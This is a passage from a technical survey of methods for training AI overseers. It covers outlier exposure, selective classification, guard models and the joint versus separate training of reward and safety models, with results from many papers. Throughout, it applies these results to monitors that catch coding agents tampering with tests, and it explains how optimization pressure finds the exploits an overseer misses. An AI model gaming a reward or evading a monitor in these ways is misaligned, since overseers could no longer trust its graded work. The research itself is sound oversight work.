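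The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when the classifier puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. The detector is still the classifier's top probability, so the network needs no extra head.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers on this loss with $w = 0.5$ and tested them on kinds of outliers they had not used in training. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after training with only natural photographs as outliers.

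Outlier exposure often helped less when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training classes. When a classifier of 365 kinds of scene had to flag 69 other kinds, its false alarm rate was 87.3% before outlier exposure and 87.5% after. A CIFAR-100 classifier's rate when flagging CIFAR-10 images fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, although a CIFAR-10 classifier's rate when flagging CIFAR-100 images fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the network soon memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. In text experiments, they found that outliers should resemble the ordinary data, because otherwise the network can satisfy the detection loss using superficial cues. An overseer trained on crude, staged tampering could likewise learn to rely on superficial cues.

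The effect on the original task depended on when the detection objective entered training:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Classification error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Outliers added in fine-tuning | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| Outliers present from the start | 4.26% | 6.15% |

Fine-tuning hardly reduced accuracy, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues chose $w$ to avoid that. Joint training from the start improved both objectives, as an auxiliary loss can when it also reduces overfitting. However, this is only one example, and the joint model was trained on many images that were not in the ordinary classifier's training data.

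### SelectiveNet and its rejection head

Outlier exposure uses one output for both jobs. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead gives the network a separate head whose output determines whether it answers. This is designed for selective classification, in which a model may decline to classify some inputs. Coverage is the share of images the model classifies, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. A model that classifies 80 of 100 images and gets two of them wrong has 80% coverage and a selective risk of 2.5%.

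SelectiveNet has three heads on a shared network: one classifies the image, one outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for whether to accept it, and an auxiliary head classifies every image during training only. If $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on image $i$, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ and $c$ is the coverage the developer wants, the first two heads train on

$$L_{\text{select}} = \frac{\sum_i g_i \ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + 32\,\max(0,\; c - \bar g)^2.$$

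The network can lower the first term by giving hard images a small $g$, but the second term penalizes it for rejecting too many. For example, suppose two images have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 0.8. If the network fully accepts both, the total is 1.05. Lowering $g$ to 0.2 on the hard image reduces the first term to 0.42, but coverage falls to 0.6 and the penalty adds 1.28, for a total of 1.70. At $g = 0.6$, coverage is exactly 0.8 and the total is 0.81.

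The full loss gives equal weight to the rejection objective, $L_{\text{select}}$, and the auxiliary head's ordinary classification loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a subset of images before it had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong subset.

On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error was 0.86%, against 1.05% for an ordinary classifier that rejected its least confident answers. At 70% coverage, the figures were 0.32% and 0.42%. But SelectiveNet differs in both how it rejects images and the loss used to train its classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

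*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) separates the effect of SelectiveNet's training from the effect of its rejection head. The researchers trained SelectiveNet as usual, then ignored the head and rejected images by the classifier's own confidence. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 80% coverage, error fell from 6.00% to 4.47%, so the head trained for rejection was a worse detector than the classifier's confidence. The paper attributes SelectiveNet's advantage to a classifier that generalizes better. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, as accuracy on all images rose only from 85.68% to 86.23%. The size of the head's disadvantage may depend on the data. In one set of results from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), SelectiveNet's head and plain confidence differed by less than the margins of error.

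Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with another kind of confidence head suggest that the training examples matter more than the head. On Tiny ImageNet, a head trained only on familiar images had an AUROC of 0.634 for detecting outliers, slightly below the 0.653 of the classifier's own confidence. After outlier exposure, its AUROC was 0.906.

Studies of selective classification report error at a fixed coverage because AUROC can rank classifiers differently. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) repeats this point. Suppose one classifier gets 50 of 100 images wrong but gives every mistake lower confidence than every correct answer. Its AUROC for detecting its mistakes is 1, yet if it must answer 80 images, at least 30 of its answers will be wrong. A classifier that gets only one of the 100 images wrong will give at most one wrong answer, even if its confidence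 scores don't help identify the mistake. An overseer's score for detecting its own grading errors is similarly hard to interpret without its error rate.

### Better at unfamiliar images, worse at its own mistakes

Outlier exposure seems to have almost no downside if one measures only classification accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also measured how well the classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes on familiar classes. They set the confidence cut-off to accept 95% of correct answers and counted the mistakes that were also accepted. The results below are for one network design on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

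| Training | Mistakes accepted | AUROC, mistakes | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 0.931 | 0.986 |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 0.948 | 0.969 |

With outlier exposure, the classifier became much better at flagging unfamiliar images but accepted more of its own mistakes. The AUROC for detecting mistakes barely changed, so the harm here was mainly at the strict cut-off. On CIFAR-100, the harm extended beyond that cut-off, and the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.864 for the same design.

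Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how the outlier loss changes the network's internal representation. The network packs each class into a tighter cluster to keep familiar images away from the outliers. This helps with unfamiliar images, which lie far from the clusters. But misclassified images already lie close to correctly classified ones, and tighter clusters remove information about which images were hard. The loss also lowers confidence on correct answers, bringing it closer to the confidence on mistakes.

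Some of the conflict between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting mistakes exists without any detection training. On the ordinary network, the top logit, which Vaze and colleagues recommend for spotting new classes, had an AUROC of 0.931 for unfamiliar images, compared with 0.923 for the top probability. For mistakes, the top logit had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.931 for the top probability. Both scores came from the same weights, so these differences came only from the choice of score.

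OpenMix adds a "reject" class and blends each outlier with an ordinary training image. A blend of 70% bird and 30% outlier gets the label 70% bird and 30% reject, which teaches the network to be unsure near the edges of its classes. Neither change was enough alone. Adding the reject class without blending left the share of accepted mistakes at about 30%, and blending with evenly spread labels instead of the reject class raised it to 49.7%.

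With both changes, accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.2%. The outliers may account for little of this gain, since blending ordinary images with one another had already given 96.7%. OpenMix also lost some of outlier exposure's advantage on unfamiliar images, so it improved the trade-off without removing it. Similarly, training an overseer to flag tampering could make its confidence a poorer guide to its own grading errors, and a test of grading accuracy alone would not detect this.

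### Where the analogy fails

Nobody chose the scene photographs or emojis in these experiments to get past the classifier, and Hendrycks and Gimpel left inputs designed to fool a detector to separate work. A coding agent that tampers with tests, however, may produce a patch that looks ordinary. The overseer can then be confident in a high grade for the same reason that the exploit succeeded, and a detector that flags only low-confidence grades will miss it.

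Outlier exposure also relies on a varied sample of outliers to represent those the classifier will encounter later. This is reasonable when the test images come from a fixed collection, but less reasonable when the overseer's score is the reward for training another model, because training then favors whatever the overseer misses. Suppose an overseer recognizes 19 of 20 ways to tamper with a test. It misses 5% of tampering if agents choose among the 20 at random, but 100% if training leads every agent to the one it doesn't recognize.

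## Joint and separate training of safety classifiers and reward models

Researchers have trained several language-model overseers both jointly and separately. Guard models that report each safety label in its own field mostly gain from joint training or lose very little. Small reward models that score helpfulness and harmlessness with one number do worse than specialist models on many tests. One explanation is that joint training hurts when a single score must represent two conflicting preferences. The evidence fits this explanation, but the experiments also differ in model size, data and labels.

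### Guard models with several labels

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a guard model to decide whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the response to it is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. Refusals need their own label because a harmless response can still be a mistake. For example, if a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, a refusal is harmless but wrong.

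The training set has 86,759 examples, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to write all three labels in separate fields. They also trained a single-task model for each label. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with the joint model's score first in each cell.

| Label | Public benchmarks | WildGuard test set | Jailbreak part of that test set |
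|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 86.1 / 86.0 | 88.9 / 89.2 | 85.5 / 84.2 |
| Response harm | 82.4 / 76.4 | 75.4 / 74.8 | 68.4 / 67.2 |
| Refusal | 92.8 / 93.3 | 88.6 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 87.0 |

Jailbreaks are prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training. The only public benchmark for refusals is based on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models are too cautious.

In Rao and colleagues' results, the joint model does better except on XSTest refusals and on prompt harm in their own test set, though their conclusion mentions only the first exception. Most of the gaps are small. XSTest has 449 responses, 178 of them refusals, so half a point of F1 amounts to about two responses.

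The one large difference, 6 points on response harm, probably comes from extra data. About 9,500 of the training prompts came from older safety datasets written by human annotators and had no responses attached, so a single-task response classifier presumably couldn't use them. When the researchers retrained the joint model without these prompts, its F1 for response harm on public benchmarks fell to 76.4, the same as the single-task score. Labels for one task therefore seem to have improved performance on another, which is positive transfer. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same number of extra labeled responses would have helped more.

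Apart from any effect of shared weights, the joint model may also benefit from writing its labels one after another, because a later label can depend on an earlier one.

The experiment is good evidence that several safety labels can share a network. It is weaker evidence about adding misbehavior detection to an overseer that mainly grades answers, because none of the three labels measures answer quality.

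A newer comparison reports larger gains, but it changes much more than the number of objectives. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares TaskGuard, a classifier trained on one policy (a written rule, such as a ban on tax advice), with MultiTaskGuard, a single classifier for all policies. The researchers work at DynamoAI, a company that sells guard models. With synthetic training data, average F1 on seven public datasets was 82.0 for TaskGuard and 90.5 for MultiTaskGuard. MultiTaskGuard scored lower than TaskGuard on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers (76.2 versus 77.8), and on the company's own test of prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions meant to hijack a model (87.3 versus 88.3).

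Before fine-tuning, however, MultiTaskGuard had trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, while each single-policy TaskGuard model had at most 5,000 examples. MultiTaskGuard also used two extra loss terms, one of which makes predictions more stable under small changes to the input. Much of its advantage could come from these differences. A fairer test would give TaskGuard the same amount of training and the same loss terms.

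Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a guard model of only 0.3 billion parameters on the WildGuard training data, adding machine-generated labels for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Their ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) leaves the trained weights alone and changes how the outputs combine into a verdict:

| A prompt counts as unsafe if | Average F1 | F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset |
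|---|---|---|
| the safety output flags it | 87.0 | 73.0 |
| the safety or harm-category output flags it | 87.7 | 69.0 |
| the safety, harm-category or jailbreak output flags it | 87.3 | 66.9 |

Using the additional outputs caught more of the clearly harmful prompts but caused more false alarms on borderline ones. This works much like lowering the cut-off for flagging a prompt, so the results show the effect of flagging more prompts, not whether training on the extra labels made the safety output itself better or worse.

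### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Tanwar and Atanasova ran a more controlled experiment with reward models. They trained 54 models, starting from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 networks with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of about 161,000 human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. One part concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The helpful-only and harmless-only specialists each trained on one part, and the mixed models trained on both.

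On held-out pairs from the same collection, the mixed models were less accurate than the specialists.

| Starting network | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
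| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The gaps are approximate because each specialist handled only its own part of the data, while the mixed model handled both. In the SmolLM2 family, the disadvantage of joint training shrinks steadily as the network grows, as expected if the objectives compete for capacity. The GPT-2 family doesn't follow this pattern, though the accuracy of its large mixed models varied unusually widely between seeds.

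The three kinds of model differed much more on outside benchmarks. In the tests below, the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures are averages over all the networks.

| Test | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy (ordinary requests) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar Natural (following instructions) | 44.4% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
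| LLMBar Neighbor (adversarial version) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Refusals Dangerous (dangerous requests) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |

The most striking result is on LLMBar Neighbor, an adversarial set in which the worse answer looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to such answers, and that joint training removes this robustness.

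The AlpacaEval result suggests a simpler explanation. The harmless-only models picked the better answer to ordinary requests only 17.8% of the time, far below chance, so they systematically scored the worse answer higher. A model that does this will do well on any test in which the attractive answer is the wrong one. The harmless-only models also scored below chance on LLMBar Natural, which suggests they had not learned to check whether an answer follows its instruction. The mixed models probably had no such skill to lose. They scored about the same as the helpful-only models on AlpacaEval Easy and LLMBar Neighbor.

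XSTest shows a similar problem with the specialists. The harmless-only models almost always scored the refusal higher than the answer, and the helpful-only models did the reverse. A harmless-only model's 98.7% on the "should refuse" half is therefore like the high recall of a detector that flags everything. Averaged over the two halves of the test, each kind of specialist was right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The mixed models averaged 75%, so only they could distinguish requests that deserve an answer from those that don't.

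Joint training still left a serious weakness. When a request was dangerous, the mixed models scored the refusal higher only 41.6% of the time. Size again made a large difference. The figure was 15.3% for the smallest SmolLM2 network, 35.7% for the middle one and 69.0% for the largest. A safety filter built on one of the smaller mixed models would let most dangerous answers through.

The mixed models averaged about 50% on the 17 helpfulness tests, one point below the helpful-only models. On the eight harmlessness tests they averaged 61%, compared with 71% for the harmless-only models and 31% for the helpful-only models. Six of the eight count some form of refusal as correct, which favors a model that always prefers refusals. The averages therefore understate what joint training contributed, although the low scores on dangerous requests are real.

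The data mix and training settings limit what these results imply about larger overseers. The mixed models trained on the two parts of HH-RLHF in their original proportion, which fixed the implicit weight $w$. More harmlessness data might have improved the scores on dangerous requests while somewhat reducing helpfulness. All the models also used the same learning rate, although the best rate can differ between a mixture and a single objective.

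### Behavioral retention

Tanwar and Atanasova propose a measure called behavioral retention to show how much of the specialists' ability survives joint training. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

The average was 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which the researchers interpret as limited transfer from the specialists to the mixed model.

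Low values are hard to interpret because the denominator includes every item that at least one specialist gets right. When the two specialists favor opposite answers to a pair, one of them must be right, so the pair always counts. Giving the same answer as the wrong specialist then lowers the mixed model's score, even if the model has preserved that specialist's behavior perfectly.

For example, suppose a test has 100 pairs. The harmless-only model gets 74 right and the helpful-only model gets a different 23 right, so the denominator is 97. A mixed model that copied the helpful-only model would get 23 right, for a retention of $23/97 = 0.24$. Tanwar and Atanasova report the same value for LLMBar Neighbor, where the specialists had about these accuracies.

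The actual mixed models did not get exactly the same items right as the helpful-only ones. On LLMBar Neighbor, the study's separate retention score for those two models was 0.38, and a perfect copy would have scored 1. But two helpful-only models trained with different random seeds would also differ on some items, and without that baseline it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the harmlessness data.

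When the specialists disagree on nearly every pair, the denominator covers almost the whole test, and retention is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On the "should refuse" half of XSTest, retention was 0.864 and accuracy was 86.1%. A more informative measure would count only the items that both specialists get right:

$$\frac{|C_{HS} \cap C_H \cap C_S|}{|C_H \cap C_S|}.$$

If the mixed model fails on these items more often than a retrained specialist does, the failures can't come from having to choose between the two preferences.

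### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons in the reward models, meaning single units in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, to find out where the objectives interfere. They ranked the neurons by average activation on helpfulness or harmlessness data, ablated the top 10% by setting their activations to zero, and tested the model again.

Ablating the harmless-only model's neurons lowered its average on the harmlessness tests by about 13 points and slightly improved its performance on helpfulness. Ablating the helpful-only model's neurons lowered its performance on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each model's neurons support the objective it was trained on and suppress the other. Ablating randomly chosen neurons did less damage, so the selected ones are important.

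The evidence for suppression is weaker. On the pairwise tests, nearly all the large changes moved the model's score toward 50%. When the researchers ablated the harmless-only model's neurons, its score on the "should refuse" half of XSTest fell from 98.7% to 71.2%, while its score on the "should respond" half rose from 5.8% to 32.8%. Its score on AlpacaEval Easy rose from 17.8% to 35.4%. Any damage that weakens a strong preference would produce this pattern, because it lowers scores where the preference is right and raises them where it is wrong. The reward scores also moved closer to zero after ablation, as expected under this explanation.

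The two specialists relied on many of the same neurons. The neurons selected in both models made up about 50% of all those selected in either one. When the researchers drew neurons at random while keeping the number in each layer the same, the overlap was only 30%. They then ablated each group of neurons in the mixed model:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed model | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
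|---|---|---|
| Selected in both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Selected only in the harmless-only model | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Selected only in the helpful-only model | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Group size accounts for some of the difference. If each specialist has $n$ selected neurons and the overlap is 50%, the number of shared neurons $s$ satisfies $s/(2n-s) = 1/2$, so $s = 2n/3$ and each specialist has $n/3$ unique neurons. The shared group is thus about twice as large as either of the others, but its effect on harmlessness tests is more than eight times as large.

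Neurons that matter to both objectives could hold information that both need, or the two objectives could pull them in different directions. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with activation patching, copying the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful-only model and once from the harmless-only model. A test scored +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

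The two specialists use the shared neurons in opposing ways when the question is whether to refuse, as one would expect of models that give opposite answers to it. This is some evidence that the objectives compete inside the mixed model, but it doesn't show that the competition causes the lost accuracy. Researchers could test that by giving the mixed model separate neurons for the two objectives, without changing its total size, and checking whether the accuracy recovers.

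### Separate models for reward and safety

Some developers avoid the problem by training two models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harm. Annotators ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. The annotators also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe.

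The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model gives each answer a cost $C$, which should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. For a prompt $x$, let $y_1$ be the more harmful answer and $y_2$ the less harmful one, and let $s_i$ be +1 if answer $i$ is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big).$$

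The first term trains the model to rank the answers, and the other two train it to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative costs. Suppose $y_1$ is unsafe with a cost of 1.0, and $y_2$ is safe with a cost of −0.5. The loss is $0.20 + 0.31 + 0.47 = 0.99$ after rounding. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.20 but raises the total to 1.95, because the safe answer now has a positive cost.

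A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project ranked pairs correctly 70.4% of the time and classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85.8% accuracy. The ranking and classification objectives share one score here and don't obviously conflict, since both require a higher score for more harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also got cleaner labels by having annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, but on only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall ones. A reward model trained on overall preferences may therefore do worse because annotators weigh helpfulness against safety inconsistently, even if the network can represent both.

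Dai and colleagues compared the two approaches by using the overseers to train a chatbot. A single overseer trained on overall preferences made the chatbot much more helpful, but improved its harmlessness far less than separate reward and cost models did. The two setups also differed in their labels, number of overseers and training algorithm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing one network.

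Meta's separate safety reward model in *Llama 2* recognized many more unsafe responses when it trained with an auxiliary safety loss. That result depends on a fixed cut-off, however, so the loss could have produced it just by shifting every score. The accuracy on different kinds of pairs is more informative:

| Pair | Without the auxiliary loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response preferred to an unsafe one | 93.0% | 94.3% |
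| Both responses safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both responses unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The model got slightly better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, with errors falling from 7.0% to 5.7%, but the change in recall greatly overstates this improvement. Ranking didn't get worse in any category, including pairs where the auxiliary loss doesn't favor either response. As with the cost model, the two objectives mostly agree, so the experiment supports adding a compatible detection loss to a single score but doesn't test adding a conflicting one.

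### Two heads on one network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested the design between one score and two networks. Their Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model, or SMORM, has a preference head and an attribute head on a shared language model. The preference head learns which of two answers people prefer. The attribute head predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. If $f$ is the shared network's representation of a prompt and answer, $u$ and $V$ are the weights of the two heads, and $a$ is the list of attribute ratings, the loss is

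$$-\log\sigma\big(u^\top f(x,y^+) - u^\top f(x,y^-)\big) + \big\|V^\top f(x',y') - a\big\|^2,$$

averaged over each dataset. The examples $(x',y')$ for the attribute head can come from a different dataset.

Both heads did better on average when trained together than when trained separately. The scores below are averages for a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

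| Training data | Preference head, separate → joint | Attribute head, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 preferences and 20,000 human-rated answers | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| 400,000 preferences and 240,000 machine-rated answers | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |

The head with less data gained more in both cases, and the preference head gained less when it had more data of its own. Both patterns agree with multi-task learning theory, although the attribute data also changed between the two rows. However, the attribute head's score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 50.0 to 48.3 in the larger setting, and from 65.1 to 61.0 with a larger base model, Mistral-7B.

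Joint training also added data, and regularization (methods that reduce overfitting) can provide much of the same benefit. In the larger setting, the plain baseline scored 68.2, a preference model also trained to generate text scored 71.5, and the jointly trained preference head scored 72.8. These averages don't show whether the attribute ratings taught the preference head something specific or mainly kept it from overfitting.

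Zhang and colleagues also prove that joint training lowers the expected error of both heads when there is enough data, but their assumptions exclude the difficult cases. They assume that the features distinguishing preferred answers are also associated with higher attribute ratings overall, and that a single setting of the shared network is correct for both heads. The second assumption is like assuming that the two true values are equal in the earlier example of averaging two estimates, in which case sharing always helps. Ratings for correctness and coherence may come close to meeting these assumptions. A tampering label might not, because an exploit that fools the grader gets high ratings.

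The Configurable Safety Reward Model is closer to an overseer with a detection objective. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training it jointly to score answers and to judge whether they comply with a given set of safety requirements, which the developer can change. It reached an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, two benchmarks that vary the safety requirements, and the researchers report that it outperformed earlier systems. A jointly trained reward model can evidently be a strong detector, but comparing it with other systems doesn't show whether the same network would have detected violations or scored answers better if it had trained on one objective alone.

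### Testing the conflicting-preferences explanation

Joint training caused little or no overall loss in the WildGuard and SMORM experiments, which used separate outputs, and in the Llama 2 ablation, where the objectives shared a score but mostly agreed. It caused clear losses in the helpful-harmless reward models, which used one score for preferences that often conflict. The conflicting-preferences explanation predicts this pattern. But the helpful-harmless models were also the smallest, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for WildGuard and 2 to 8 billion for SMORM.

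The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF is also milder than it first appears. Each pair comes from either the helpfulness part or the harmlessness part of the data, so the same pair generally doesn't have to be ranked both ways. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so a single score can, in principle, rank refusals higher for dangerous requests and lower for ordinary ones.

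Alternatively, small models may be bad at recognizing which preference applies. Consistent with this, the mixed SmolLM2 models' average over the two halves of XSTest rose from 68% to 78% to 83% as the network grew. If this is the main cause, a second head would help less than a larger network would.

A single score does have an unavoidable cost when the same pair has two opposite rankings. Suppose annotators rank every pair for both helpfulness and safety, and the rankings disagree on a share $q$ of the pairs. On each of those pairs, a single score can match only one ranking. The average of its two accuracies therefore can't exceed

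$$1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

If the rankings disagree on 30% of pairs, even a perfect model can score at most 85%. Only a shortfall below 85% can be due to interference during training.

The Safe RLHF data would allow a direct test because they include both rankings for the same answers. Researchers could start from one pretrained network and train three versions on identical data: one with a single score, one with two heads on a shared network, and one with two separate networks. They would tune the loss weight and learning rate for each version and repeat the experiment at several model sizes. They would measure accuracy separately on pairs where the rankings agree and pairs where they disagree.

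If the explanation is right, the single-score version should lose accuracy only where the rankings disagree, and the two-headed version should match the separate networks everywhere. If the two-headed version is also less accurate than the separate networks, the objectives must be interfering in the shared weights, as the neuron experiments suggest. If the single-score version loses accuracy even where the rankings agree, that would suggest the same kind of interference, or a network too small for both objectives.

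The same design would work for an overseer of coding agents, with quality grades and tampering labels in place of the two rankings. The grades and labels would disagree on pairs where a tampered patch gets a better grade than an honest one.

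## Training on the task alone and testing error detection

The most direct tests of whether training on a task alone also improves detection of bad work come from mathematics. Researchers train models only to solve problems, then ask them to judge whether given solutions are correct. The bad solutions contain honest errors, so these tests don't show whether a model would notice cheating.

Skill at solving problems could help with checking solutions, because one way to check a solution is to redo it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each, with a 20% discount for buying both. A wrong solution treats 10 dollars as the price of the pair and arrives at 8 dollars after the discount. A reward model that output only a number scored this solution 0.999 for correctness. A verifier that first reasoned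 in writing worked out the right price, 16 dollars, and scored the solution 0.0015.

Suppose a checker always solves the problem itself and accepts a solution only if the answers match. It solves a share $a$ of problems, and when the given solution is wrong, it makes the same mistake with probability $s$. If all problems are equally hard and half the solutions are correct, its accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1 - s)}{2}.$$

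With $a = 0.4$ and $s = 0.1$, checking accuracy is 65%. Raising $a$ to 0.6 brings it to 75%, so each 10-point gain in solving accuracy should add about 5 points to checking accuracy. The probability $s$ is probably higher when a model checks its own work, since it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

### Solver training and checker training compared

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each size, one copy earned rewards only for solving problems and another only for correctly judging its own solutions. Both trained for 1,000 steps.

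If 80% of a weak model's solutions are wrong, a checker that always answers "wrong" gets 80% of the possible reward without learning anything. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the checker equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in every batch, which cuts the reward for a constant answer to 50%. They also dropped problems on which every sampled solution was wrong.

They then asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

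| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent asymmetry in which learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in checking. The two smaller models fit this conclusion. At 7 billion parameters, however, training only on solving raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training on checking.

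Three models are too few to establish that side-effect detection appears once a model is large enough. The effects of solver training were +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, which average to almost zero, and the table gives no spread across repeated training runs. The paper's main evidence for the asymmetry is a slightly different measurement, of how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model judges its own solutions during training. This barely improves as the model gets better at solving. A 7-billion-parameter solver could still be bad at judging its own solutions even if it were good at judging another model's.

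The result for the smallest model is weaker evidence than it looks, because solver training may not have made it much better at solving, and a model that has hardly improved at solving shouldn't be expected to check much better. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over many answers sampled from each 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the untrained and solver-trained models both got about 23% right, and the checker-trained model got 25%. These scores may understate the gain from solver training, because reinforcement learning often improves single answers more than majority votes.

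The 1.5-billion-parameter model also started below the 50% expected from chance. It may have strongly favored one verdict or failed to give verdicts in the required form. Some of the 16.7 points it gained from checker training could come from a better threshold for flagging errors or from better formatting. Separate miss and false alarm rates would help distinguish these effects from a real improvement in spotting errors.

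### Newer models and other subjects

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) ran a similar test on a newer model and more subjects, with results that look better for error detection as a side effect of task training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy on each subject. Each model judged its own work twice, once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning alone. The table compares each copy with the fine-tuned model it started from, on one benchmark per subject.

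| Subject | Solving | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.0 → 77.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| Coding | 55.9 → 65.0 | 84.4 → 87.5 | 95.7 → 94.2 |
| Science | 42.7 → 53.8 | 48.3 → 59.1 | 73.4 → 78.5 |
| Following instructions | 79.5 → 90.9 | 81.6 → 87.4 | 72.3 → 61.6 |

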